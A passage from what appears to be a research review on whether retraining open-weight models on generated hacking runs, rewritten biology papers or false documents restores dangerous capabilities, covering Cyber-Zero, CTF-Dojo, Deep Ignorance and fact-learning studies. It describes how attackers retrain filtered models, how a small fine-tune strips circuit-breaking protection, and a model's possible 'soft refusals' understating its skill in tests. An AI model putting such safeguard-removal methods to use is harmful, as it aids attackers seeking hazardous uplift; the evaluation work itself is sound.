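|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | High school | 91 | 65.9% | 82.4% |
| NYU CTF Bench | University | 192 | 4.7% | 13.5% |
| Cybench | Professional | 40 | 5.0% | 17.5% |
| All three | | 323 | 22.0% | 33.4% |

After training, the model solved 108 challenges, up from 71. Only five of the 37 additional challenges were professional ones, and that gain alone could be luck. But Zhuo and colleagues trained eight student models from three model families, and all eight improved on all three benchmarks.

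The trained Qwen3-32B did better overall than its teacher, which scored 30.3%. This is possible because the write-ups contain human players' knowledge, which the teacher passed on without having to solve the challenges unaided.

It is less clear how much of the improvement is hacking skill. The generated runs used the same command format as the final test, so the students also practised that format. One student, a small model that other researchers had specialised for software engineering, scored 0% before training because it couldn't follow the test's basic instructions. Afterwards it scored 16.7%, almost the same as a general model of the same size after the same training. Much of its improvement must have come from learning to follow those instructions. Zhuo and colleagues report no comparison with a student trained on unrelated tasks in the same format.

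### Explaining the opposite results

A second study by the same group helps narrow down the explanation. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt 658 old challenges in isolated containers instead of using a simulated computer. They had two teacher models attempt the challenges, then trained models on the successful runs.

| | OpenAI's supervised trial | Cyber-Zero | CTF-Dojo |
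|---|---|---|---|
| Student | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-32B and seven others | Qwen3 in three sizes |
| Teacher | Precursor of o3 | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | DeepSeek-V3-0324 and Qwen3-Coder |
| Challenges used | Some of 264 | Up to 4,610 | 274 |
| Training runs | Not stated | 9,464 | 486 |
| Where the flag came from | Real challenge | Simulated computer | Real challenge |
| Result | No improvement | 22.0% to 33.4% (Qwen3-32B) | 22.0% to 31.9% (Qwen3-32B) |

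Verification can't explain why OpenAI's trial failed, since OpenAI used the stricter kind. The number of challenges can't fully explain it either. CTF-Dojo used about as many as OpenAI had available and still raised Qwen3-32B by almost 10 points. Its result was only five challenges short of Cyber-Zero's, with about a twentieth as many runs, so real execution may make each run more valuable. (The two studies also used different challenges and teachers, so this isn't a clean comparison.)

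OpenAI's trial doesn't rule out that training on several thousand challenges would have helped gpt-oss. After training on a tenth of the Cyber-Zero challenges, which is still more than OpenAI had, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 solved slightly fewer high-school hacking challenges than before, but its scores rose as the researchers added more training challenges.

A difference in writing style seems an unlikely cause. Qwen learned from DeepSeek's runs even though they weren't written in its style, and gpt-oss didn't benefit even from text in its own words.

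The students' starting skill is a better explanation. According to Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), the unmodified gpt-oss-120b solved 11 of the 40 Cybench challenges. In Zhuo and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B solved 2 before training and 7 after, still fewer than the unmodified gpt-oss-120b. The true gap is probably smaller, because the test setups differed. Qwen3-Coder solved 10 challenges in Meta's setup but only 4 in Zhuo and colleagues'. That difference of 6 is larger than the 5 challenges Qwen3-32B gained from Cyber-Zero training.

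That difference suggests that untrained models did badly in Zhuo and colleagues' tests partly because the setup was unfamiliar. If so, the generated runs taught Qwen3 how to work through a long task with that setup's tools. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in tool use and retrained it with the tools available in the test, so gpt-oss had less of this to learn.

Scoring may have contributed too. OpenAI's main hacking results appear to count a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds, whereas the two tables above give Zhuo and colleagues' scores for single attempts. Training that makes a model more reliable, without enabling it to solve anything new, would raise single-attempt scores much more than 12-attempt scores. Scoring probably isn't the whole explanation, because the Cyber-Zero students still outscored the untrained models when each had five attempts.

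Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI say that gpt-oss never refused in their hacking tests, but Meta found several possible "soft refusals", in which the model gave general advice and didn't attempt the challenge. If this also happened in OpenAI's tests of the original model, that model's score would have understated its skill.

### Security agents in 2026

Later work gives clearer evidence that training on generated runs can improve a small model. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (Normann, Happe and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on one type of task, gaining administrator rights on a Linux computer from an ordinary account. The training data consisted of 2,000 successful runs by a teacher model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, on real, freshly generated systems. Supervised fine-tuning on these runs raised the small model's success rate from 40.8% to 79.2%, and reinforcement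 learning then raised it to 93.3%.

Normann and colleagues also tested whether the teacher should see the solution. A teacher that saw it succeeded more often and took fewer steps, but some of those steps might make no sense to a student that can't see the solution. The best student was trained on runs in which the teacher hadn't seen the solution and the researchers kept all of its reasoning. This is a reason to be cautious about the hints in Cyber-Zero, which steered the contestant with knowledge a student wouldn't have in the test.

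The high success rate covers a narrow range of tasks. Ten of the 12 test scenarios involved kinds of weakness that also appeared in training, with different details. The researchers deliberately left one kind out of the training data, and all the final model's failures were on that kind. With ten attempts at each scenario, a 93.3% success rate means eight failures in 120 attempts, so the model solved the unfamiliar scenario only twice in ten attempts.

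Developers have also begun to fill the gap in coverage that OpenAI admitted. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which an open-weight model from Xiaomi has to trigger known bugs in real software. Tens of thousands of confirmed bugs are available for this, compared with OpenAI's 264 puzzles. However, checking a solution by running it is harder here than checking for a flag, because a program can crash for reasons unrelated to the bug in question. A common check accepts an input only if it crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one. If the repair was incomplete, this check wrongly rejects a correct solution and the student is penalized, as it would be for finding a real mistake missing from o3's answer key.

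Models have become much better at hacking since these students were tested. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, November 2025) reported that GPT-5 came 25th in one of that year's hardest live competitions, ahead of 93% of the human participants. The challenges were new, so it couldn't have memorised the solutions. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) summarises tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in February 2026, in which the best models solved nearly all the medium-to-hard challenges and a substantial share of the hardest ones. According to Engadget, GPT-6.2 Astra had solved the institute's hardest cybersecurity test by the end of 2026.

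Scores still depend heavily on the budget. Milner and colleagues allowed each model only $3 per attempt, and the median model found the flag in 36% of the Cybench challenges. Even so, anyone retraining an open-weight model now would probably start with much more of the general agent skill that gpt-oss lacked in 2025. OpenAI's trial can't show whether training on a stronger model's solutions would improve such a model further.

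## The Deep Ignorance experiments: real papers, generated questions and false documents

Outsiders don't know exactly what data gpt-oss was trained on before OpenAI retrained it, so it is hard to tell what the retraining added. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Deep Ignorance* by training their own models from scratch. Most of the researchers work at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, or at the UK AI Security Institute. They wanted to know whether leaving dual-use biology out of the training data makes an open-weight model safer, and whether an attacker could later add the missing knowledge.

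In Deep Ignorance, researchers also trained some models on false biology papers, expecting this to make the missing knowledge even harder to restore. Instead, the false papers often raised the models' scores on biology tests. A higher score after retraining therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model has gained new knowledge.

### Models that had not read the papers

Each model has 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The first 500 billion came from web pages. The last 50 billion, used in the annealing phase, included far more academic text and instruction-following examples.

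The researchers trained one model on all the data. For the filtered models, they flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000 specialist terms. Their "strong filter" removed all the flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of the web pages and 9.4% of the annealing documents. Their "weak filter" did the same for the web pages, but in the annealing phase they ran a small classifier on the flagged documents and kept about half.

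The models are otherwise identical, so a clear difference in their biology scores almost certainly comes from the filtering. Filtering did little harm to the models' other abilities. On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, the unfiltered model scored 44.9%, the weakly filtered one 44.8% and the strongly filtered one 43.2%.

### Multiple-choice and cloze tests

The biology test was WMDP-Bio, a public proxy benchmark of 1,273 multiple-choice questions. In the usual format, the model sees the question with four options and picks a letter, so random guessing would score about 25%.

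In a cloze test, the model never sees the options side by side. Suppose the question is "How long does this dough take to double at 24 °C?" and the options are 20 minutes, 90 minutes, six hours and two days. The evaluator gives the model the question four times, each time followed by a different answer, and calculates how probable the model finds that answer. The most probable one counts as the model's choice. Long answers need a correction, because each extra token lowers the total probability. A simple version is to average over the $n$ tokens of the answer:

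$$\text{score}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(a_i \mid \text{question}, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})$$

The researchers used both formats because WMDP-Bio is easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They also showed three larger models only the options, without the question, and these models still scored between 50% and 55%. All three got the same 405 questions right in this way. If their successes had been independent, they would have agreed on only about 180, so they were probably using many of the same clues. (Memorised answers can't fully explain this, since one of the three has a reported knowledge cutoff before the test came out.)

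O'Brien and colleagues set these 405 "shortcut" questions aside and used the other 868 for their main multiple-choice results. For the cloze test, they left out 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

| Model | All 1,273 | 405 shortcut questions | Other 868 | Cloze (1,076) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 53% | 73% | 43% | 36% |
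| Weak filter | 41% | 57% | 34% | 27% |
| Strong filter | 40% | 49% | 35% | 24% |

On the cloze test, the filtered models' scores are indistinguishable from chance, given a margin of error of two to three points either way. On the 868 multiple-choice questions, they score about 9 points above chance. That could reflect leftover knowledge or leftover shortcuts, because the researchers removed only the questions that all three larger models had guessed correctly. The published totals imply that the best of the three still answered about 34% of the remaining 868 correctly without seeing the questions, which is about what the filtered models score when they see them.

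### Two passes over the real papers

To imitate an attacker, the researchers trained the models on 24,453 biology papers that the makers of WMDP-Bio had collected. Training covered the papers twice, totaling 305 million tokens over about 10,000 steps, and took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Of the ten earlier studies that O'Brien and colleagues list for comparison, only one used more than 2,000 steps. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't compare their attack with OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss, because Wallace and colleagues did not report the number of examples or steps.

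O'Brien and colleagues plot the results without printing the scores. According to EleutherAI's blog post about the study, *Deep Ignorance*, every model's biology score rose, but the filtered models stayed noticeably below the unfiltered one. The researchers also tested circuit breaking, extra training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it handles a forbidden subject. A small amount of the same attack removed that protection.

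The papers were relevant to the test because WMDP-Bio's questions were based on papers from this collection. The models were trained on the collection twice and still scored lower than a model whose original training had covered the subject.

However, the attack trained the models on the papers as written, where a fact may appear only once, in the middle of a long sentence about something else. It did not test whether question-answer versions would have restored more of the missing knowledge. They might well have, because models often learn a fact better from several paraphrases than from a single statement.

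The researchers could have tested fairly directly what generated questions add by repeating the attack with exams they had already generated. To help their filter recognise the subject outside scientific papers, they had used a model to rewrite the papers as articles, lectures and multiple-choice exams. This produced about 60,000 documents, roughly three per paper used. They trained the filter's classifier on these documents but did not use them in the attack.

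This also affects O'Brien and colleagues' argument about how difficult an attack would be. They concede that 10,000 training steps is not very many, and that an attacker who can manage 100 can probably manage thousands. They expect finding good data to be harder, and note that the WMDP data sets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. A teacher model could make this easier by turning a few documents into many training examples, although it can't reliably add facts that neither it nor the documents contain. They also acknowledge that it is poorly understood how the effort put into a hazardous data set relates to its effect on a model.

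Some of the early publicity claimed more than the results supported. In University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly available AI models performing dangerous tasks* (2025), Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts", but its scores did rise with further training. In a later post, O'Brien (2026) worries that the Deep Ignorance paper "painted a too rosy picture of data filtering". He points out that attackers can still retrain a filtered model on relevant data or put the missing text in the prompt.

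### A thousand questions written by Claude

The researchers had tested the second kind of attack in 2025, using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the teacher model. They gave it 1,000 abstracts from the same collection of papers and had it write one multiple-choice question about each. Each question had to be one that an expert could answer without the abstract, and that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it.

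The Deep Ignorance researchers also tried to prevent the shortcuts that spoil WMDP-Bio. They asked Claude to avoid making the correct answer the longest, and they decided in advance which letter would be correct. They don't describe having experts check the finished questions.

The filtered models scored close to chance in the closed-book version, where they didn't see the abstracts, but almost as high as the unfiltered model in the open-book version, where they did. EleutherAI suggests that the small gap arose because models do best when they can combine stored knowledge with the text they are given. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model lowered its open-book score, but no combination of defences held up when the model was retrained and then given an open-book test.

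The answer options in Claude's questions probably gave fewer clues to the correct answer than those in WMDP-Bio, because the filtered models got about 40% on the full WMDP-Bio but were near chance on Claude's closed-book questions. The good open-book scores suggest that most of the answer keys agree with the abstracts. Neither result shows that an expert would find the questions important or even sensible.

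An evaluator who relies on closed-book tests can underestimate an attacker who has the documents. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues argued in a footnote that a model would probably add little for such an attacker, who could read the documents directly. O'Brien now thinks he gave too much weight to the chatbots of that time. He knows how to code but says he still gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that automate his experiments. Similarly, an attacker who can read a laboratory protocol might still benefit from a model that can work with it.

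### False papers and higher scores

The false papers were meant to strengthen the filter's effect. Anthropic researchers had previously changed a model's beliefs by training it on generated documents. O'Brien and colleagues reasoned that if ignorance makes a model hard to retrain, false beliefs might make it even harder. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the collection of biology papers in two ways and mixed the results into the training data for the annealing phase of strongly filtered models.

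In the first version, Claude replaced important numbers, names and technical terms with wrong ones that would look plausible to a non-expert. A bread guide altered this way might say that the dough doubles in 25 minutes at 24 °C, or that salt speeds up the yeast. In the second version, Claude kept the main subject of each paragraph but replaced the specialist content with high-school vocabulary about cells until the text made little sense, as if the bread guide still discussed dough but called it a kind of saucepan.

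When the researchers later retrained these models on the real papers and tested them with multiple-choice questions, the false documents seemed to slow learning slightly, as intended. On their other evaluations, the false documents were more likely to raise the biology scores than to lower them. O'Brien and colleagues found no compelling evidence that adding false documents worked better than filtering alone.

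The full results appear only in a chart, so the size of the increases is unclear. The main text of the peer-reviewed version, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* (2026), doesn't cover the experiment, so it is easy to miss.

### Why false text might help

A document that is entirely false shouldn't teach a model correct facts. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the false papers taught their models to recognise biology vocabulary and concepts, which helped the models exploit shortcuts in the tests.

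A question about bread shows how this could work. Suppose a test asks why salt slows the rising of dough and offers these options:

- It draws water out of the yeast cells.
- It freezes the flour.
- It turns the oven down.
- It makes the bowl heavier.

A student that has read many pages that mention salt, water and yeast cells together can pick the first option, even if every page made a false claim about them.

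Several results from the same study fit this explanation. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, so a model can do well on it without knowing any biology. The filtered models scored 49% and 57% on the 405 shortcut questions, although they were at chance on the cloze test. The researchers also tried to raise scores by directly altering the models' internal activity. This worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions but not on cloze questions, and they again suspect that the models learned general tricks for multiple choice.

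None of this tests the explanation directly. The longest-answer trick shows that shortcuts exist, but not that the false papers taught models to use them. Shortcuts based on comparing options also can't explain higher scores on cloze tests, where the model isn't given the options together. The chart of results covers more than multiple choice, and the false papers seemed to help the defence only on multiple choice after retraining. Familiar vocabulary better explains any cloze gains, because it can change which answer the model assigns the highest probability.

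Some of the increase may also have come from true statements. For the first version, the researchers had Claude leave common-knowledge biology unchanged and alter only college-level material. The strong filter had removed whole documents, including their basic biology, so these rewritten papers could have restored some of that basic material. Claude may also have missed some advanced claims it was supposed to change. O'Brien and colleagues report no estimate of how much of the rewritten text was false.

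They give another reason why the false papers did not lower scores. Claude rewrote each document separately, which probably did not give the models a coherent set of false beliefs. If one page says that dough doubles in 25 minutes and another says nine hours, a student has no single wrong answer to learn, but can still learn the vocabulary, which is the same on both pages.

Practice with the test format probably explains little. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained finished models on 98,764 general multiple-choice items, after removing any that their biology filter flagged. On the 868 biology questions, the unfiltered model rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the weakly filtered one from 33.9% to 35.8%. Each model gained fewer than 20 questions, and the gap between them stayed at about 10 points. The models had already seen many questions in this format during annealing. The false papers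 were rewritten scientific text, which gave no obvious practice in choosing among four options.

### Using false data as a control

The control copy described earlier, which was trained on questions about cheese, accounts for practice with the format, but its training questions don't contain words such as "hydration" and "proofing". If these words alone help the student guess, comparing it with the control copy would wrongly count that benefit as knowledge of bread.

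A better control is a copy trained on false data about bread. The false data should match the true data in amount of text, vocabulary, question format, answer length and everything else except correctness. The evaluator trains one copy on each data set for the same number of steps and gives both the same test.

Suppose the student scores 35 before this training. The copy trained on false data scores 40, and the copy trained on true data scores 46. An evaluator who tested only the copy trained on true data would report an improvement of 11 points. But training on false data also raised the score by 5 points, so at most 6 of the 11 reflect true content.

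The reason for saying "at most" is that false data can also lower a score. Let $C$ be the gain that both data sets produce through vocabulary, format and shortcuts, $K$ the further gain from true content, and $H$ the loss from believing false statements. If the starting score is $S_0$, then

$$S_{\text{false}} = S_0 + C - H, \qquad S_{\text{true}} = S_0 + C + K$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

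$$S_{\text{true}} - S_{\text{false}} = K + H = 6$$

If the false data misled the student enough to lower its score by 2 points, then true content added only 4 points and the shared effects added 7. An evaluator can keep $H$ small by giving each fact a different wrong value every time it appears, so that the student stays ignorant instead of learning one particular wrong answer. Piecemeal rewriting may have defeated the researchers' original purpose, but it would be useful here.

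The cheese copy is still worth training because it can separate the shared effects. If it scored 37, about 2 points would come from format and, with $H$ close to zero, the other 3 would come from the vocabulary and shortcuts of baking.

*Deep Ignorance* doesn't include this comparison. The researchers mixed the false papers into the annealing phase, among billions of other tokens, but used the real papers in a separate round of training afterwards. The second set of false papers would also make a poor control, because its high-school vocabulary differs so much from that of the originals.

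One assumption behind the subtraction is that the false data contains no true statements that help on the test. If such statements had added 3 points, the false-data copy would have scored only 37 without them, and true content could account for as many as 9 points. An evaluator should therefore have someone check a sample of the false data as well as the true data.

On a test with 868 questions, the difference between scores of 40 and 46 has a margin of error of nearly 5 points either way if the two results are treated as independent. Comparing the two copies question by question would usually narrow that margin. Repeating the training would show how much the scores vary between runs.

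Subtracting the false-data copy's gain from the true-data copy's gain assumes that knowledge and shortcuts help on different questions, and this is the assumption most likely to mislead an evaluator. Suppose the false-data copy gains five questions out of 100 through vocabulary alone. The true-data copy might gain the same five because it has learned the answers, plus six more. The evaluator would then attribute only six points to true content, even though the true-data copy had learned 11 answers. This error understates the danger, because an attacker could use all 11. The best remedy is a test that is harder to guess, such as one with written answers, although long written answers are harder to grade.

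## Harmless-text experiments on learning facts from generated questions and paraphrases

The Deep Ignorance attack used biology papers in their original wording, so it does not show whether generated versions would have taught the models more. Researchers have compared original and generated text mainly on harmless material, such as short stories, Wikipedia articles, financial reports and invented biographies. Most of these experiments use continued pretraining, in which an already trained model is trained further to predict the next token of ordinary text.

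### From 1.3 million tokens to 455 million

A small collection of documents mentions most of its facts only once or twice, which is rarely enough for a model to learn them. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this by having a teacher model write many more words about the same documents. They used 265 articles and short books, from science fiction to journalism, totaling 1.3 million tokens. The closed-book test had 4,609 four-option questions, each of which named the article and its author.

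In their method, EntiGraph, the teacher, GPT-4 Turbo, first lists the people, places and concepts in a document. It then takes them two or three at a time and, with the document in view, writes about how they are related. From the bread guide it might write one text about salt and yeast, and another about salt, temperature and rising time. Twenty items make 190 pairs and 1,140 triplets, so the teacher can write many different texts about a short document. Yang and colleagues covered all the pairs and some of the triplets, producing 455 million tokens, 350 times as much text as they started with.

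The student was Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters:

| Training text | Amount | Closed-book score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 39.49% |
| Raw documents | 1.3 million tokens, four passes | Below 39.49% |
| Paraphrases | Up to 38 million tokens | Clearly below EntiGraph |
| Generated questions and answers | 28 million tokens | Similar to EntiGraph |
| EntiGraph text | 455 million tokens, two passes | 56.22% |

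Yang and colleagues plot the middle three results but do not give exact scores. They had tuned the number of passes over the raw documents, so more repetition would probably not have improved that version. They suggest that heavy training on such a narrow set of texts damaged the student's general English, and that each fact appeared in too few forms. They stopped generating paraphrases at 38 million tokens because the gap was already clear.

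The generated questions worked very well for the size of the dataset, but they cost over $5,000 because the teacher model had to process a long article each time to produce a few short questions. The researchers didn't generate more because of this cost.

The teacher's own memory of these stories could explain some of the improvement but not all of it, because GPT-4 scored only 51.30% without the documents and the student ended up scoring higher. The student without EntiGraph training scored 60.35% when it could search the documents during the test. Training on EntiGraph text therefore gave the student about 80% of the improvement it got from searching the documents.

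### How accuracy grows with the amount of text

Yang and colleagues argue that EntiGraph rearranges the facts in the source. It adds no new ones. If one page of the bread guide connects salt with slower yeast and another connects slower yeast with a longer rise, a student may learn both links but not the link between salt and a longer rise. A generated text about salt and rising time states that link directly.

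Their mathematical model treats knowledge as a set of links between pairs of items. Suppose each new text has a chance $a$ of covering a particular link. After $t$ texts, the chance that at least one has covered it is $1-(1-a)^t$. Some links lie on many paths through the source and turn up quickly, while others are rare. Averaging over all links gives a curve that rises fast, then slows and levels off. It levels off below 100% if some pairs aren't connected in the source, even indirectly.

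For the real scores, the researchers approximated this curve with three terms, where $x$ is the number of generated tokens in millions and $y$ is accuracy in percent:

$$y = 64.5 - 13.8\,(0.9989)^x - 8.5\,(0.8961)^x - 3.9\,(0.0546)^x$$

The last term falls nearly to zero within roughly the first million tokens. The middle term halves every 6 million tokens, and the first halves only every 630 million. The formula gives about 48% at 10 million tokens, 52% at 100 million and 56% at 455 million. Doubling the text again should bring the student to about 59%.

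The ceiling of 64.5% is much less certain than the rest of the curve. At 455 million tokens, about 60% of the slowest term is still left, so its final size is mostly extrapolation. Even so, an evaluator who trains students on several amounts of text can estimate how much a larger data set would add, but can't tell from a single run whether the score was still rising.

### One invented life, told several ways

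According to *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023), a student model learns more from a fact stated in different words because a model can store a text perfectly and still be unable to retrieve the facts in it. Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people and trained small models from scratch on their biographies, so that no model could have seen the facts before.

Each biography had six sentences, always in the same order. One might look like this:

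> Ilse Marrow Tennant was born on 9 May 1987. She grew up in Bergen. She studied at the University of Leeds. Her subject was geology. She worked for Norbeck Shipping. Her job was in Aarhus.

A paraphrase with the sentences in a different order might start:

> Norbeck Shipping employed Ilse Marrow Tennant. Her degree was in geology. She spent her childhood in Bergen.

The test question is "Which company did Ilse Marrow Tennant work for?", and the answer is "Norbeck Shipping".

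After pretraining on the biographies, the models learned to answer questions about half of the people, and the researchers then tested them on the other half. A model pretrained on one biography per person could recite the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five differently worded and reordered biographies per person, accuracy rose to 96.6%.

In the fixed version, the employer always comes after the birth date, home town, university and subject. The model can predict "Norbeck Shipping" from those details together, without linking the company to the person's name. The question gives only the name, so the model can't answer it. In the reordered versions, the employer sometimes comes first, and the name is then the only useful information for predicting it.

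Allen-Zhu and Li checked this by training simple classifiers to read facts from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. With one fixed biography, a classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the text named it. With five varied biographies, it succeeded nearly every time right after the person's name. Sentence order mattered a lot. Five rewordings in the same order reached 41%, while the same sentences in five random orders reached 70%.

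Questions can also help if they are included early enough in training. When the researchers mixed questions about half of the people into the original training, with only one biography per person, accuracy on questions about the other half reached 86.6%. Questions made up 80% of the entries in that mixture. The researchers compare the model's learning to studying for an exam, because it first learned facts from the questions and only later connected them with the biographies.

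If a student model has memorised hazardous documents but fails the test, its low score would look to an evaluator like missing knowledge. Training the model on a different set of texts might have let it use the same facts.

### New facts and false answers

Training a student model on new facts can also make it worse at answering questions it could already answer. To measure this, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first tested which questions their student, Google's PaLM 2-S, could already answer. The questions were about real people, places and companies, such as where someone was born. The researchers asked each question 170 times, using ten different prompts. For each prompt, they collected one answer made of the model's most probable words and 16 answers with some randomness.

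They sorted the facts into four groups:

| Group | The model's answers before training | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer always right | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer sometimes right | 23% |
| Weakly known | Right only in some of the random answers | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% |

The training sets were the same size but had different shares of unknown facts. The student learned most of the known items within a few passes but needed much longer for the unknown ones. Its score on separate test questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned only a small fraction of the unknown items. By 50 passes it had learned everything in the training set, and its test score had usually fallen.

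None of the people or places in the test appeared in training, so the new facts couldn't help with it. Gekhman and colleagues found that a simple formula described the scores fairly well:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3K - 8.3U$$

$K$ is the share of the whole training set made up of known items the model has learned, and $U$ is the same share for unknown items. When half the training items are known and half are unknown, learning all the unknown items should lower the score by about 4 points. The measured score fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8%.

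The damage was much worse when every training item was unknown. On test questions from the highly known group, the student's accuracy dropped from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after full training. The researchers count the new errors as false answers about things the student used to know, though they can't tell whether it forgot the facts or merely stopped using them. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, which is one possible cause of the drop.

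Stopping training early or removing the unknown items prevented most of the damage. Neither helps an evaluator who wants the student to learn new facts. Replacing the answers to unknown items with "I don't know" kept accuracy at 61.8% on the questions the student answered, but it answered fewer than 60% of all the questions.

The study covers one model and one question format, and each fact appeared in a single form. The losses might be smaller with varied text. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, a tenth of the training batches came from general web text to limit forgetting. When they asked the students for more detailed summaries of the stories from memory, the student trained on raw documents made many more false claims, while the EntiGraph student made only a few more.

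### When the teacher invents a fact

Gekhman and colleagues used only true facts as their new facts. They considered using false ones but worried that models might learn those differently. If a teacher invents a fact, the student will normally have no trace of it and so will never give it as an answer before training. Sorting facts by what the student knows would therefore put the invented fact in the unknown group, along with the true facts that the evaluator wants to teach.

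A student model that learns an invented fact may repeat it when asked about that subject, and may also become less reliable on other subjects. In a test of dangerous capabilities, both effects would lower the score and make the student look safer than an attacker's version trained on accurate data.

Training on many paraphrases reduces the effect of random errors but can reinforce consistent ones. Suppose a teacher model writes 50 versions of a passage about how long dough takes to rise, and each version has an independent 5% chance of containing a wrong number. Two or three versions will be wrong, probably in different ways, and the other 47 or so will agree on the right number. But if the teacher has learned the false claim that salt kills yeast, it may repeat it in all 50 versions. The student model is then trained on that false claim in the varied forms that make facts easy to retrieve.

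Yang and colleagues read a few of the books and checked some of the text generated from them. They found no false statements, but they expect more errors with difficult material such as research papers. Material on hazardous subjects is usually more like research papers than the short stories.

### Later comparisons

The best direct comparison so far comes from Meta. Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, had a model suggest ways to study each document, such as making a timeline or linking a new fact to a familiar one, and then carry out each suggestion separately. In one version, the model also knew what kind of test the student would take. The researchers generated about 4 billion words for each method and trained Llama 3.1 8B for 20,000 steps. These are its scores in percent, on obscure questions about Wikipedia articles and on questions about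 company financial documents:

| Training text | Wikipedia | Finance, finding information | Finance, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Raw documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 | 17.6 |
| Generated questions | 47.9 | 44.2 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading, test unknown | 63.3 | 66.2 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, test known | 66.3 | 61.5 | 25.2 |
| Paraphrases, questions and Active Reading | 66.7 | 64.5 | 26.1 |
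| No training, documents supplied | 65.9 | 84.7 | 44.4 |

Raw text raised the scores here, which somewhat weakens Yang and colleagues' result. The student model and test differed, and harder questions left more room for improvement. But repetition was still the weakest method by a wide margin.

Generated questions also look less special in the table, where they clearly beat paraphrases on Wikipedia but not on finance. Scores for both methods levelled off as the amount of text grew, while Active Reading was still improving at 4 billion words. Mixing all three methods scored only 0.4 points higher than Active Reading alone on 3,449 Wikipedia questions, which is well within chance. Variety seems to matter more than the question-and-answer form.

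Lin and colleagues left out EntiGraph because, they said, it had done worse than generated questions in the 2024 study. Yang and colleagues themselves describe the two as similar, so the comparison doesn't settle whether Active Reading is better than EntiGraph.

Later work also suggests that five versions of a fact are often too few outside Allen-Zhu and Li's tidy biographies. In *SPA* (2026), a student trained on five generated texts for each of 200 Wikipedia passages reached only 58.2%, and training on 27 texts per passage gave a better result. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) used 200 to 300 very short documents per invented subject in each language, to imitate how facts are scattered across real text.

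How much text a student needs also depends on the training method. *DKL* (2026) reports that its method gained only 2.24% from an eightfold increase in generated questions, while a rival method gained more than 10%. *KItCAT* (2026) adds some variety without a teacher by corrupting the input text during training, a technique that can be combined with paraphrases or EntiGraph text.

For a fixed set of documents, adding other kinds of writing may help a model learn more than adding more paraphrases. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) started with 36 documents and generated 49 paraphrases of each, almost 11 million tokens in all. It also generated blog posts, textbook chapters and question-and-answer posts, and concludes that models learn better when these are added. The blog and question-and-answer posts together came to only about 1 million tokens.

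The teacher doesn't always have to be strong. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) found no significant difference between paraphrases by GPT-4o and paraphrases by the small student, Llama-2-7B. GPT-4o seemed better when the mixture included generated questions, but this may be because its questions resembled those in the test.

### Covering the source and covering the field

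More generated text can help a student learn more of what the documents contain, but it can't supply facts missing from both the documents and the teacher's knowledge. Suppose a baking test has 200 questions. The student can already answer 90, and a bread guide contains the answers to 80, including 30 of those 90. Learning everything in the guide would bring the student to 140. If the teacher correctly adds answers to another 20 questions from its own knowledge, the limit rises to 160. The remaining 40 questions might be about sourdough, which the guide doesn't cover, so rewriting the guide can't supply their answers.

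The limit includes facts that follow from the source even if it never states them, such as the link between salt and rising time. It doesn't include the results of experiments that nobody wrote down.

The main experiments on stories and Wikipedia make coverage look easy because the researchers chose documents that contain the answers to their test questions. In a test of a whole field, the documents may not contain the answers. If a student scores badly, the evaluator needs to know whether the documents lacked the answers or the student failed to learn them. The evaluator can check by giving the student the relevant documents during the test. A large improvement would suggest that the student failed to learn the answers, while no improvement would suggest that the documents lack them or that the student can't use the documents.

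Enlarging the source can also weaken recall of the facts already in it. When Lin and colleagues added 4 and then 16 times as many Wikipedia articles to the training set, the student recalled much less about the original ones. They reversed this loss by raising the learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the model, and mixing in much more general text. An evaluator who adds thousands of loosely related papers to a small, relevant set could therefore lower the score by accident.

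### What carries over to hazardous subjects

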